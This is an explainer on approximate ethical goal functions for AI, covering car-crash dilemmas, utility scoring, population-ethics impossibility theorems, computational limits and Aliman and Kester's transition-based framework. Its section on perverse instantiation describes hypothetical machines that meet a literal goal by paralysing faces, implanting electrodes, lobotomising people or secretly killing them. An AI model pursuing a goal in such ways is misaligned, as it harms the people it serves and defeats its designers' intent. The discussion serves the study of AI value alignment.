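# Approximate ethical goal functions: building moral objectives for AI without a settled ethical theory

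## What is an approximate ethical goal function?

An ethical goal function is an explicit formula that scores an artificial intelligence (AI) system's possible actions by how acceptable people would find them, so that the system can act on a society's moral judgements. Researchers call these functions approximate because people do not generally agree on any ethical theory and nobody can score every situation in advance. Self-driving cars are the standard example.

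Valley News' *Self-driving cars will have to decide who should live* (2018) opens with a car whose brakes fail as it speeds towards a busy crosswalk. A homeless person and a criminal are crossing, and two cats are in the opposing lane. The car can stay in its lane and hit the people, or swerve and hit the cats. Most people find this choice easy. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 40 million decisions about such dilemmas through an online platform, and respondents overwhelmingly preferred to save humans over animals. They presumably found it harder to choose between two elderly people and a pregnant woman, or between passengers and pedestrians. In every version, the car has a fraction of a second to act and can't make moral judgments of its own, so someone must decide beforehand how bad it is to hit a person or a cat.

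The dilemma in this stark form is rare, as Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* points out, and safer cars may make it rarer. Cars still need scores, because on every trip they move risk from one person to another, for example by passing a little further from a cyclist and a little closer to an oncoming lorry.

### Scores and choices

A utility function assigns each option a number, so that a system can choose the option with the highest number. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes the goals of a future advanced AI as a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs. Engineers often use the broader term "goal function", which also includes the loss functions they use to train neural networks.

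Some moral rules give only an ordinal ranking, which orders outcomes from better to worse without measuring how much better or worse they are. For example, according to IBTimes UK's *Driverless cars must kill animals and damage property before injuring humans*, German regulators drew up guidelines that put human life above animals and property and bar a car from choosing between people by age or physical condition. This ranking settles the case of the cats, provided that the car is certain to hit whatever is in its path.

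But outcomes on a road are rarely certain. Suppose the two pedestrians will almost certainly jump clear, so staying in lane has a 0.5% chance of killing them, while swerving is certain to kill the cats. The choice now requires cardinal scores, which show how far apart the outcomes are as well as their order. The numbers in the table are invented, with zero for an outcome where nobody is harmed.

| | Score if the cats die | Score if the people die | Expected score of swerving | Expected score of staying | Choice |
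|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scoring | −10 | −10,000 | −10 | −50 | swerve |
| Second scoring | −10 | −1,000 | −10 | −5 | stay |

Both scorings rank the outcomes in the same order but lead to opposite actions. The choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, so multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, would not change it. A rule to protect people "at all costs", read strictly, would make the car swerve even if the pedestrians' risk of harm were one in a billion. A cardinal function replaces that absolute priority with a finite rate of exchange between outcomes, which somebody then has to defend.

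The car's software lists the available actions. It then uses its world model, a representation of the surroundings that predicts what will happen next, to find the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities. It multiplies each outcome's score by its probability, adds up the products to get each action's expected utility, and selects the action with the highest expected utility. The moral judgments are all in the scores, but a car with excellent scores can still do harm if its vision system misidentifies a child as a plastic bag.

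### Ethical theories and moral judgements

One place to look for the scores is an ethical theory, and three families of theory dominate discussions of machine ethics.

Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, favour the act that produces the most total happiness. They would say the car should take whichever course leaves people best off overall, even if that means steering into someone who was in no danger.

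Deontologists judge an action by whether it follows moral rules or respects people's rights, whatever the consequences. A deontologist may forbid a swerve that kills one bystander even if it would save two people ahead.

Virtue ethicists start from the agent's character and motives, and ask what a just or compassionate person would do. This approach is awkward to apply to a car, because its software has no character in the ordinary sense, and the question arguably becomes one about the character of the people who built it.

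All three are normative, meaning that their proponents want to establish what one ought to do. Descriptive ethics is the empirical study of how people make moral decisions. Nadisha-Marie Aliman, of Utrecht University, and Leon Kester, of the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, are the main developers of ethical goal functions, and in *Moral programming* (2022) they place their work on the descriptive side. They call their framework for writing these functions augmented utilitarianism, though it is not a form of utilitarianism. According to *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), if a society wants to maximise expected utility, by a measure of its own choosing, the framework helps to identify what that society should want a machine to do.

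Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that even an accurate description of what people do or believe can't establish what ought to be done, because people could be mistaken. Someone also has to decide whose judgements count, and whether to exclude those of people who are clearly unethical. These are normative decisions, and a developer who installs a descriptive model in a car has made them, knowingly or not. Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, instead of looking for the true moral theory. Aliman and Kester's position is compatible with much of this, since they leave the choice of goal to society, but society still has to make that choice even if the framework is called non-normative.

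### Where the term comes from

The worry behind approximate ethical goal functions predates the term. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), warned that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they want. In *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) argued that designers cannot supply a procedure for every failure and situation, because there are too many combinations of states and actions. They proposed that humans instead give the machine "goal functions", which include rules, norms, constraints and moral values and specify the utility of every possible outcome of its actions. The machine then works out the procedure.

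Aliman and Kester took this up the following year in *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations* (2019). They argued that advanced AI forces society to provide ethical goal functions that a machine can process, and that humans must therefore quantify their ethical conceptions. Their *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019) defines ethical goal functions most fully, as explicit cardinal utility functions that society, or a representation of it, creates with the help of science and technology.

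Aliman and Kester had two reasons for wanting people to write the function rather than have a machine infer it. First, psychologists and neuroscientists already know a good deal about how moral judgement works, so a designer need not start from ambiguous raw behaviour. Second, if the goals are separate from the problem-solving machinery, a legislature or regulator can be responsible for the goals, and the manufacturer for how competently the car pursues them. Aliman and Kester also cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and conclude that the function must be a model of human ethical intuitions. The theorem applies only loosely, since a car's objective does not regulate anyone's intuitions. They argue more convincingly that a function that fails to match people's intuitions will eventually recommend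 something that offends them.

The main alternative is to let a machine learn what people find acceptable. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and works out which objective would explain it. A language model trained on human text can also produce moral judgements on request. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, prefer explicit functions for cars, because regulators can read them, investigators can trace a decision back to them after a crash, and legislators can change them. People cannot inspect or revise a neural network trained on thousands of hours of driving in these ways, and its engineers cannot easily undo the effect of a bad example. But hand-written knowledge is expensive and prone to error, and systems built from explicit rules are poor at recognising objects in camera images. Gros and colleagues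 therefore propose a hybrid, in which neural networks handle perception and an explicit ethical goal function guides the choice of action. They base this proposal on the known weaknesses of each approach and did not test the two side by side. The approaches also differ less than they seem to, since engineers train even a purely learned system against some objective that they wrote down. An explicit design sets out the moral part of that objective where people can find it and argue about it.

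### Two senses of "approximate"

Ethical goal functions are approximate both because their designers have limited time to specify them and because the people they are meant to represent disagree about who should be included.

Designers have no agreed ethical theory to copy. Gros and colleagues note that consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists can disagree about what counts as moral harm, as well as which harms matter most. People's actual judgements don't provide a single standard either, because people disagree with one another and change their minds. Aliman and Kester therefore describe moral models as heuristics, provisional models of something that keeps changing. They adopt the philosopher Karl Popper's view that all knowledge is fallible, and infer that designers must make every such model updatable from the outset.

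The number of situations causes a different kind of error. In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester concede that nobody can obtain scores for all possible future scenarios, so one can only try to approximate the function. Suppose a traffic situation has twenty attributes, meaning morally relevant features such as physical harm or legality, and each has three possible levels. That makes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, distinct situations. A person scoring one every second without stopping would need about 110 years.

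A formula avoids this problem by scoring attributes instead of whole situations. If the attributes' contributions add up, forty numbers are enough, two for each attribute, because one of its three levels is set to zero. But the sum will be wrong wherever attributes interact. For example, breaking a traffic law may matter very little when it prevents an injury and a good deal when it only saves time, but a plain sum gives it the same penalty in both cases. Designers can reduce this error with more survey answers and a better formula, but neither will make a utilitarian and a deontologist agree.

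### Five design decisions

Anyone who writes an ethical goal function has to decide what to take as input, how to get the weights, how to combine the views of different people or theories, how to test the result, and how to revise it.

If a feature is left out of the formula, no choice of weights can make it affect the score. Gros and colleagues list physical damage, psychological damage, moral responsibility, legality and damage to the vehicle as a starting set of inputs for cars, and would let members of the public propose additions. Choosing inputs also means choosing between explanations of people's moral preferences. People may favour children in a crash because children are vulnerable, or because everyone deserves a fair span of years and children have had the least of theirs. Functions built on these two reasons would both rank a healthy child above a healthy adult, but could give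 different priority to a frail person of ninety.

A weight is a number that sets how much an attribute counts in the total. Researchers can ask people to rank attributes by importance, as Gros and colleagues propose to do for both high-risk and low-risk scenarios, or infer weights from people's choices between described outcomes. The two methods can produce different weights, because someone may rank legality near the top of a list and then ignore it in a choice where an injury is at stake.

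Different people will arrive at different weights, but a car can act on only one set at a time. Suppose half of a population counts passengers twice as heavily as pedestrians and the other half does the reverse. Averaging the two gives a function that weights passengers and pedestrians equally, which neither group chose but which may be a reasonable compromise. A designer who gives some credence to both utilitarianism and deontology faces a similar problem when combining them into one objective.

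The obvious way to test the function is to check whether its scores match people's judgements on new cases. Aliman and Kester also propose showing people simulations of future events before deployment and measuring how pleasant or unpleasant they find them, and tracking society's satisfaction with the system or its effect on well-being after deployment. A function could pass one of these tests and fail another if, for example, people approved of each decision a car made but were worse off from the decisions taken together.

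Finally, revision needs a schedule and someone responsible for it. Aliman and Kester compare it to voting in a democracy, where regular elections register changes in opinion. Long intervals leave machines acting on judgements that people have abandoned, while very short ones expose the function to passing moods. Attackers could also exploit any procedure for changing the function. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* warns that malevolent actors could modify the function during deployment, and recommends that ethical goal functions be public.

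## Why not build in a single ethical theory?

A designer could settle most of these decisions at once by programming one ethical theory into the machine. Hedonistic utilitarianism, for example, supplies the inputs (only pleasure and pain), the weights (everybody counts equally) and the way to combine them across people (add them up).

Critics of building a single ethical theory into AI object that a powerful machine could carry out the theory in ways its supporters would reject. They also argue that any ranking of populations by welfare violates some strong moral intuition, and that most ethical theories are impossible for any computer to apply exactly.

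### Perverse instantiation

Perverse instantiation means achieving a goal as literally stated, but in a way that the people who set it would reject. Aliman and Kester collect examples from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Bostrom imagines a machine given the goal "make us smile" that paralyses people's faces into permanent grins, and another given the goal "make us happy" that puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. Yampolskiy imagines a machine given the goal of making all people happy that either lobotomises everyone or kills everyone so that no unhappy people remain.

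The grins, electrodes and lobotomies all depend on a poor definition of happiness. Psychologists have fuller definitions, such as the PERMA model, which counts positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. A lobotomised population would do badly on most of these. But a better definition doesn't rule out killing everyone, because the statement "all people flourish" is logically true when there are no people. Aliman and Kester add their own example, in which the machine carries out a genocide without the survivors' knowledge, until the few people left all flourish.

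They blame these cases on a function that counts only how future people feel and leaves out how the people writing it feel about what the machine would do. A simpler fix is to maximise total well-being, which falls to zero when everybody is dead. This works for both killings if the victims' lives were worth living, but it leads to the repugnant conclusion, described below.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm argue more broadly against giving a very capable machine any existing ethical theory. They imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and permanently enforce whatever moral principles people give it throughout the universe. The genie is powerful enough to reach its goals by unexpected methods, and it follows specifications exactly, without common sense to fill the gaps. They think a self-improving AI could be much like this genie.

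They argue that if such a machine's goal were to maximise pleasure, it might fill its surroundings with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each endlessly repeating its best experience. A machine that minimised human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One that maximised the satisfaction of desires might find it easier to rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground than to satisfy their existing desires, which are inconsistent and conflict with other people's. They think rules are no better. A machine could find a way round a rule outside its goals, and a rule inside its goals, such as "do not harm humans", needs exact definitions of "harm" and "humans".

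These are predictions from thought experiments, and Muehlhauser and Helm concede that they can't show every theory would fail. They leave more than a dozen untested, including Kantian deontology, virtue theories and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off.

Their argument also depends on how much the machine can do. A car that can only steer, brake and accelerate cannot rewire anyone's brain, so a pleasure-maximising car might drive sensibly. The worry about common sense has weakened since 2012, because a language model will normally answer that people who ask for happiness don't want electrodes in their brains. But a machine that maximises a fixed formula will still take whichever action scores highest, even if its software can predict that people would object.

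An ethical goal function that researchers build from surveys poses the same danger if it leaves out something important. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest aiming instead for what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. They admit that nobody knows how to calculate this, whose values to start from, or how far different people's values would converge. Their argument is therefore mainly against giving any fixed objective to an extremely powerful machine, and only partly against ethical theories.

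### The repugnant conclusion

Many large decisions, such as those on climate or health, change how many people will exist. Total utilitarians evaluate the results by adding up everyone's lifetime welfare, where welfare above zero means a life is worth living and welfare below zero means it is not.

Suppose one policy leads to 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each, and another to 10,000 billion people with a welfare of 0.2 each. The totals are 1 trillion and 2 trillion, so a total utilitarian must prefer the second policy, even though it leads to lives barely worth living. The same holds for any welfare level above zero if the population is large enough. At 0.001 each, 2 million billion people would also have a total of 2 trillion. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who described these as lives of potatoes and Muzak, called this the repugnant conclusion.

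Average utilitarians avoid the repugnant conclusion by maximising welfare per person, but they would sometimes rather create one person whose life is not worth living than two people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this the sadistic conclusion. For example, if the population is one person with a welfare of 100, adding two people at 1 lowers the average to 34, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 49.5.

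Philosophers and economists have tried several compromises:

- Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a formula that behaves like total utilitarianism for small populations and like average utilitarianism for large ones. In the example above, one version of it scores the two results at about 92 and 94, so it also favours adding the miserable person.
- Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up. If that amount is 5, the 10,000 billion people at 0.2 have a hugely negative total, which removes the repugnant conclusion. But two new people at 1 now lower the total by 8, and one new person at −1 lowers it by only 6.
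- Theodore Sider described a formula that gives less and less weight to people further down the ranking of welfare. It can favour a small gain for the best-off person over a larger loss for someone else, and Sider rejected it for that reason.
- The maximin principle looks only at the worst-off person. It implies that no number of excellent lives could make up for one life slightly below zero.

### Arrhenius's theorem

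Arrhenius proved that no further compromise of this kind can succeed. His theorem covers every complete ranking of possible populations that depends only on people's welfare. He asks such a ranking to meet six conditions:

- If everyone in one population is better off than everyone in another of the same size, the better-off population is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
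- There is some number of excellent lives that makes up for one life slightly below zero. Adding them all is at least as good as adding the same number of people with lives barely worth living.
- Some population of equally well-off people is so good that no population of lives barely worth living is better, whatever its size. This excludes the repugnant conclusion.
- Adding people whose lives are below zero is never better than adding people whose lives are above zero. This excludes the sadistic conclusion.
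- A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

No ranking can meet all six conditions. The proof works for many sets of numbers. The table gives one, which works if a population of 10 billion people at 100 is good enough for the fourth condition and 10 billion excellent lives are enough for the third.

| Population | Members | How it compares |
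|---|---|---|
| P | 40,020 billion at 0.2 | At least as good as Q, which is the same size but unequal and has a lower average |
| Q | 20 billion at 100, and 40,000 billion at 0.1 | At least as good as R, which adds a bad life to the same 20 billion instead of good ones |
| R | 20 billion at 100, and one person at −1 | At least as good as S, because 10 billion excellent lives make up for the bad one |
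| S | 10 billion at 100, and 10 billion and one at 0.4 | At least as good as T, for the reasons below |
| T | 10 billion at 100, and 40,010 billion at 0.3 | Better than P, because everyone in T is better off than everyone in P |

S and T both add people to the same 10 billion. If S's additions make things worse, then T's are at least as bad, because T adds more people and they are worse off. If S's additions don't make things worse, S is at least as good as the original 10 billion. By the fourth condition, the original 10 billion are at least as good as a population of 40,020 billion people at 0.4. That population is at least as good as T, because it is perfectly equal and has a higher average. So S is at least as good as T in either case.

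Together, the comparisons in the table imply that P is at least as good as T and that T is better than P, which is a contradiction. Anyone who wants a consistent ranking must give up at least one condition, but the theorem doesn't show which one. Aliman and Kester point out that deontologists face the problem too. A deontologist who thinks better outcomes count for something, at least when no rule settles the matter, also needs a way to rank outcomes.

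### From the theorem to a safety risk

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argues that this is a practical danger. People have inconsistent moral intuitions, but they can notice a troubling result and stop. A machine that maximises a strict objective function ranks every outcome. If that ranking depends on welfare, it must break at least one of Arrhenius's conditions, and the machine will act on the troubling result if the situation arises. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as medical decision tools and autonomous weapons, should not have objective functions in the strict mathematical sense.

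He proposes objectives with uncertainty built in, and considers two kinds. The first is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. For example, it could rank T above P but not rank S against T, which breaks the circle. The second is a probability distribution over complete rankings. For example, a machine might give a 70% probability to one ranking and 30% to another.

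Eckersley also calculates how much uncertainty the second method needs. Any complete ranking must reverse at least one of the five comparisons in the table, so the probabilities the machine assigns to each being reversed must add up to at least 1. At least one of those probabilities must therefore be 1/5 or more. In general, if *n* comparisons form a circle, the machine must assign at least one of them a probability of 1/*n* or more of being wrong. If it divided the uncertainty equally among the five comparisons in the table, it could assign each a probability of at most 80% of being right.

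Neither kind of objective determines the machine's choice by itself. With a partial order, the machine may have to choose between two outcomes it cannot rank, so it needs another rule, such as asking a person. With a probability distribution over rankings, it could average each outcome's scores and pick the highest, but the averages form a complete ranking, so Arrhenius's theorem applies again. The uncertainty protects people only if designers make the machine take some precaution when it is uncertain. Eckersley ends with two unproven conjectures about how uncertain objectives relate to severe unintended consequences.

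Arrhenius agrees that his proof fails if the ranking is incomplete, but he doubts that this is a satisfactory solution. If welfare is all that matters, and one person's welfare can be compared with another's, it is hard to see why we couldn't compare a very happy population with a barely contented one. This objection is weaker against Eckersley, whose machine can leave two populations unranked simply because its designers don't know which is better. Aliman and Kester claim instead that the theorem doesn't apply to functions with richer inputs than welfare.

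### Limits on computation

Even a designer who had found the correct theory would need a computer that could apply it. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) studies how many steps a machine needs to solve the problems that ethical theories pose. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube, and intractable if the number grows exponentially. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs.

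Stenseke introduces the idea with the example of a salad bar. Ingredients that taste good separately can taste awful together, so finding the best possible salad requires considering every combination, and thirty ingredients allow more than a billion.

An emergency planner can face the same problem with lives at stake. Suppose a flood-response system can use any combination of 60 measures, and their effects interact. Closing a road, for example, changes how useful an extra ambulance is. There are about 10¹⁸ combinations. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 37 years, and each further measure would double the time. Even if the system could score every outcome perfectly, it couldn't check every combination in time to find the best plan.

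Stenseke finds obstacles for all three families of theory. A consequentialist machine has to compare whole plans, infer causes from uncertain evidence, and act in a changing environment that it can only partly observe.

Deontology may require less computation, since a machine could check one action against a short list of rules, but the computation grows when the rules are general, when their words need interpretation, or when the right action depends on what others will do. Some rules are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can apply them correctly in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program will eventually halt. For the same reason, if a rule forbids starting programs that will eventually erase a patient's records, no machine could determine in every case whether a program is forbidden. A machine could still follow the rule by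 starting only programs that it can prove harmless, but it would then refuse some harmless ones.

Virtue ethicists emphasise character that people develop through experience. Stenseke treats this development as a machine learning problem, in which a machine would need enough examples and computing time to learn to behave well in new situations.

Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible is weaker than it may sound. Most of the analysis concerns the worst cases, and the cases a machine faces in practice may be quick to solve. Many of the intractability claims also assume that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their answers are to check. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. People can't compare 10¹⁸ rescue plans either, so a machine that quickly finds a good plan may still do better than they would.

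These limits also apply to an ethical goal function, since a car that maximises one has to search through plans and predict their results. The computational argument is therefore a reason to approximate, whether the objective comes from one theory or several. But Stenseke sees benefits in hybrids that combine rules with evaluating outcomes. For example, a flood-response system could use rules to discard most plans and then compare the outcomes of the few that remain.

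### Accepting a counterintuitive result

A defender of one theory can reply to Arrhenius by giving up a condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists accepting the conclusion as one of eight responses to it. Several philosophers, including R. M. Hare, Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö, have argued that its repugnance is an illusion or a misunderstanding, for instance because people may be unable to imagine what 10,000 billion lives amount to. *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* argues that machines give us another reason to be tough with our intuitions, because specifying ethics formally forces us to discard many that prevent a coherent system.

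Accepting the repugnant conclusion doesn't solve the problem, however. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), Arrhenius proved another theorem from weaker conditions, aimed partly at people who accept it. They may still want to reject the very repugnant conclusion, in which the larger population also contains people in terrible suffering. For example, 10 billion people at −100 and 20,000 billion at 0.2 have a total welfare of 3 trillion, three times that of 10 billion people at 100. A total utilitarian must therefore prefer a world with 10 billion lives of agony to one where everybody thrives.

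A committed utilitarian can consistently accept this too. But even if that utilitarian is right, most people would not want a machine to act on such a ranking. An ethical goal function is supposed to express a society's moral judgements, so its designers can't dismiss a judgement that nearly everyone shares just because it is awkward to formalise.

### Ordinary decisions

The other reply is that machines will rarely face the choices the theorem concerns. Eckersley lists a version of this reply as "small-scale evasion". A car does not choose between populations of 10 billion and 10,000 billion, so its designers can probably ignore population ethics.

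In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) extend the reply to much larger decisions. They consider a programme to improve the education and social status of young women in developing countries. It would make lives better, and some women would choose to have fewer children. If this slowed climate change enough to allow more good lives later on, average and total welfare would both rise, so people who want to maximise either one would approve. The example assumes that the effects are known, which they rarely are, but it shows how theories that disagree in principle can recommend the same policy.

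Versions of Arrhenius's conditions can all be satisfied at once if they apply only to populations below some enormous limit, such as 10⁸⁰, an estimate of the number of atoms in the universe. This removes the contradiction, but not necessarily the uncomfortable comparisons. One of the proposed functions matches total utilitarianism below the limit, so it would still rank 10,000 billion people with welfare 0.2 each above 10 billion with welfare 100 each. The practical reply relies more on such choices being unlikely than on the limit.

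Ethical theories do not always lead to the same conclusions, and Arrhenius and colleagues identify some of the exceptions. Environmental changes often affect the number of wild animals more than their average well-being, so average and total utilitarians may disagree sharply about them. Two theories can also imply the same best policy but differ on the alternatives. In one of their examples, eliminating carbon emissions entirely is best under both theories, but a 90% cut is only slightly worse for an average utilitarian and much worse for a total utilitarian. A system that had to trade emissions against health spending would therefore need the correct theory.

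## What information must a moral objective take into account?

Aliman and Kester think an ethical goal function needs information about who acted, what they did, whom it affected, and who is judging, in addition to how well off people are afterwards. Classical utilitarians judge an action only by that outcome. Aliman and Kester start from two results in cybernetics, Ashby's law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem, and then draw on psychology to work out which inputs the function needs.

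### The law of requisite variety

A regulator is anything that acts to keep some result steady, as a heating system does with room temperature. Ashby's law limits how well a regulator with few possible responses can do this.

Suppose a heater has two settings, and there are eight possible outdoor temperatures. At either setting, each outdoor temperature produces a different indoor one. Any given indoor temperature can therefore arise from at most two outdoor temperatures, one for each setting. So the room will have at least four different temperatures over the year, however cleverly someone controls the heater. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form:

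V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) is the variety left in the result. If variety is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, the heater's figures are 3 − 1 = 2, which means four temperatures. K is the variety that passive buffers, such as a room's thick walls, remove.

Aliman and Kester apply the law of requisite variety to moral judgement. The disturbances are cases that people judge differently, and the utility function has to respond to them correctly. If people's judgement of an act depends on something the function leaves out, such as how the act makes them feel, somebody can construct a case that the function scores wrongly. Aliman and Kester conclude that designers should increase the function's variety by adding relevant knowledge.

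The conclusion is right, but Ashby's law is hardly needed to reach it. A function by definition gives the same score to two cases if its inputs are the same for both, so if people judge those cases differently, it will be wrong about at least one. Ashby's law is about the number of possible responses, and even a crude utility function has many, since its score can be any number. The law also doesn't help a designer choose inputs, since adding pedestrians' eye colour to a car's objective would increase the objective's variety but make it worse.

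Aliman and Kester also suggest reducing the variety in people's moral judgements. They speculate that if everyone had a high level of well-being, people's experiences would become more alike and their judgements would converge. They offer no evidence for this, and prosperous, contented people still disagree about abortion and eating meat.

### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves a narrower claim than its title states. In the paper, a regulator is successful if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. As a simple example, the following table gives the temperature of a room for each kind of day and heater setting.

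| | Heater on high | Heater on low |
|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 20° | 10° |
| Mild day | 30° | 20° |

A heater that runs on high on cold days and on low on mild days always keeps the room at 20°, so the entropy of the room's temperature is zero. Suppose it instead runs on low, at random, on one cold day in ten. If half of all days are cold, the room is at 10° on 5% of days, and the entropy rises to about 0.29 bits.

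The proof generalises this. If a regulator gets different outcomes from the same state of the system, it could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the one that is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore gets only one outcome from each state. If several actions would produce that outcome, it needs only one of them, so the simplest optimal regulator has a single action for each state, for example high when it is cold and low when it is mild. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model of the system.

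John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the title and summary of the original paper on the good regulator theorem may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he points out that the proof assumes the regulator already knows the state of the system. The regulator therefore has nothing to work out, and a device that simply copied the state as its action would count as a model. The theorem can be extended to regulators that have only indirect data, but it then shows only that the best simple regulator behaves as if it had first worked out the state. Its internal workings may be quite different. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, add that artificial life researchers have produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

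Low entropy is not necessarily good, either. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a regulator that does nothing and lets the streets fill with garbage, which is perfectly predictable. Wentworth replied that one can define the outcome so that minimising its entropy amounts to maximising expected utility, but agreed that the 1970 proof does not cover that version.

Wentworth proved that a regulator must contain a model of the system if four conditions hold. First, it makes optimal decisions. Second, it receives information in stages, so it has to store some for later. Third, it stores as little as it can. Fourth, the later information determines which task it faces, and the possible tasks are varied enough that any difference in its beliefs about the system would matter to at least one of them. The information it stores is then equivalent to a probability distribution over the system's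 possible states.

Neither theorem gives Aliman and Kester much support. A car regulates the traffic around it, so under the 1970 theorem its actions would depend on the traffic, and morality would play no part. Treating the public's reaction as the outcome would bring morality in, but then a car that outraged everybody on every trip would be a perfect regulator. Wentworth's theorem is more relevant, since it implies that a machine that has to satisfy people in many different situations would need to store what it has learned about their moral views. But that conclusion is about the machine's memory, whereas an ethical goal function is written for the machine by society. Their simpler argument, that a function must match people's intuitions to avoid offending them, needs neither theorem, though it is difficult to determine which distinctions people actually make.

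### From outcomes to transitions

Most people distinguish between causing a death and allowing one. Suppose a man is struggling in a harbour, close to an unmanned rescue boat. The boat could run him down and return to its mooring, or it could stay at its mooring and let him drown. Classical utilitarians use a function of the form U(s'), where s' is the state that results. If the result is the same in both cases, the function must give both the same score, say −1,000. To score them differently, the function needs the action as an input too. It could then score running the man down at −1,000 and letting him drown at −600.

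The starting state also matters. Suppose a household robot can put a bicycle in Ann's shed or in Ben's. People will want it to stay in whichever shed it started in. A function U(s'), which scores only the resulting state s', ranks the two results in the same order every time. It must therefore either score theft above leaving the bicycle in place for one of the starting sheds, or score the two equally for both. A function U(s, a, s'), where s is the starting state and a is the action, can rank the results differently depending on where the bicycle started. Aliman and Kester call s, a and s' together a transition, and argue that ethical goal functions have to score transitions.

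A defender of U(s') could reply that the result should include the history, as in "the boat has killed a man" or "Ann's bicycle is in Ben's shed". Any function of transitions can be rewritten as a function of results by storing the starting state and the action in s'. The notation therefore matters less than whether the function receives this information, which it does not if the designer gives it only a snapshot of the aftermath.

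Two people can also score the same transition differently. Ann may think that letting the man drown is almost as bad as killing him, while Ben thinks it is much less bad. Aliman and Kester therefore write U_x(s, a, s'), where x is the perceiver, the person whose judgement the function models. Strictly, the function should also include the time, because people change their minds, but they leave it out for simplicity and rely on regular updates to the function.

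### The perceiver's state of mind

To find out what else a person's score depends on, Aliman and Kester turn to neuroscientists such as Lisa Feldman Barrett, who hold that the brain constructs every mental state from bodily sensations, sensations from the outside world, and past experience. A moral judgement is a mental state, so it should depend on all three. This gives the first equation of their 2019 paper on requisite variety, which has two steps:

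M = m_x((s, a, s'), B_x, P_x, E_x)

U_x(s, a, s') = v_x(M)

- B_x is the bodily input: signals from inside the perceiver's body, which people experience as feeling more or less pleasant and more or less agitated.
- P_x is the perceiver's memory of earlier experiences.
- E_x is the sensory input from the perceiver's surroundings.
- m_x combines these inputs with the transition to give M, the perceiver's mental state.
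- v_x converts that mental state into a number.

For example, Maria watches a short film in which the boat leaves the man to drown. She is well rested, the room is quiet, and she once lost a friend at sea. Her mental state is distress, which v_x converts into a score of −800.

The equation is meant to prevent perverse instantiation. If Maria were asked about the secret genocide described earlier, she would judge the whole transition, including the killing, and her horror would result in a very low score. This protection works only if someone asks her and she sees the whole plan.

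Aliman and Kester call the equation naive and simplified. They say little about v_x, except that it is scientifically determined and that the perceiver chooses it. This is a serious gap, because v_x sets the distances between scores, and those distances determined whether the car with the failed brakes swerved or stayed in its lane.

A deeper problem is that the equation includes everything that causes a judgement, even causes that are not good reasons for it. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester cite evidence that people tend to judge moral events with more detachment when they read about them in a second language. A perfectly accurate model would reproduce this effect and might score the same death differently depending on the language of the questionnaire, a difference few people would want a car to act on.

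Aliman and Kester want to correct some distortions. They note that people are poor at predicting how they will feel about future events, and suggest letting people experience the events in virtual reality before scoring them. But calling an influence a distortion requires a standard of good judgement, which a purely descriptive framework can't provide.

### Agents, victims and harm

Equation 1 is so general that almost any theory of moral judgement would fit it. For more specific guidance, Aliman and Kester use the theory of dyadic morality, developed by the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray. According to this theory, people compare an act with a mental template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient, the one affected by the act. The more clearly they perceive such harm, the more immoral they judge the act to be. Broken norms and unpleasant feelings also contribute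 to this judgement.

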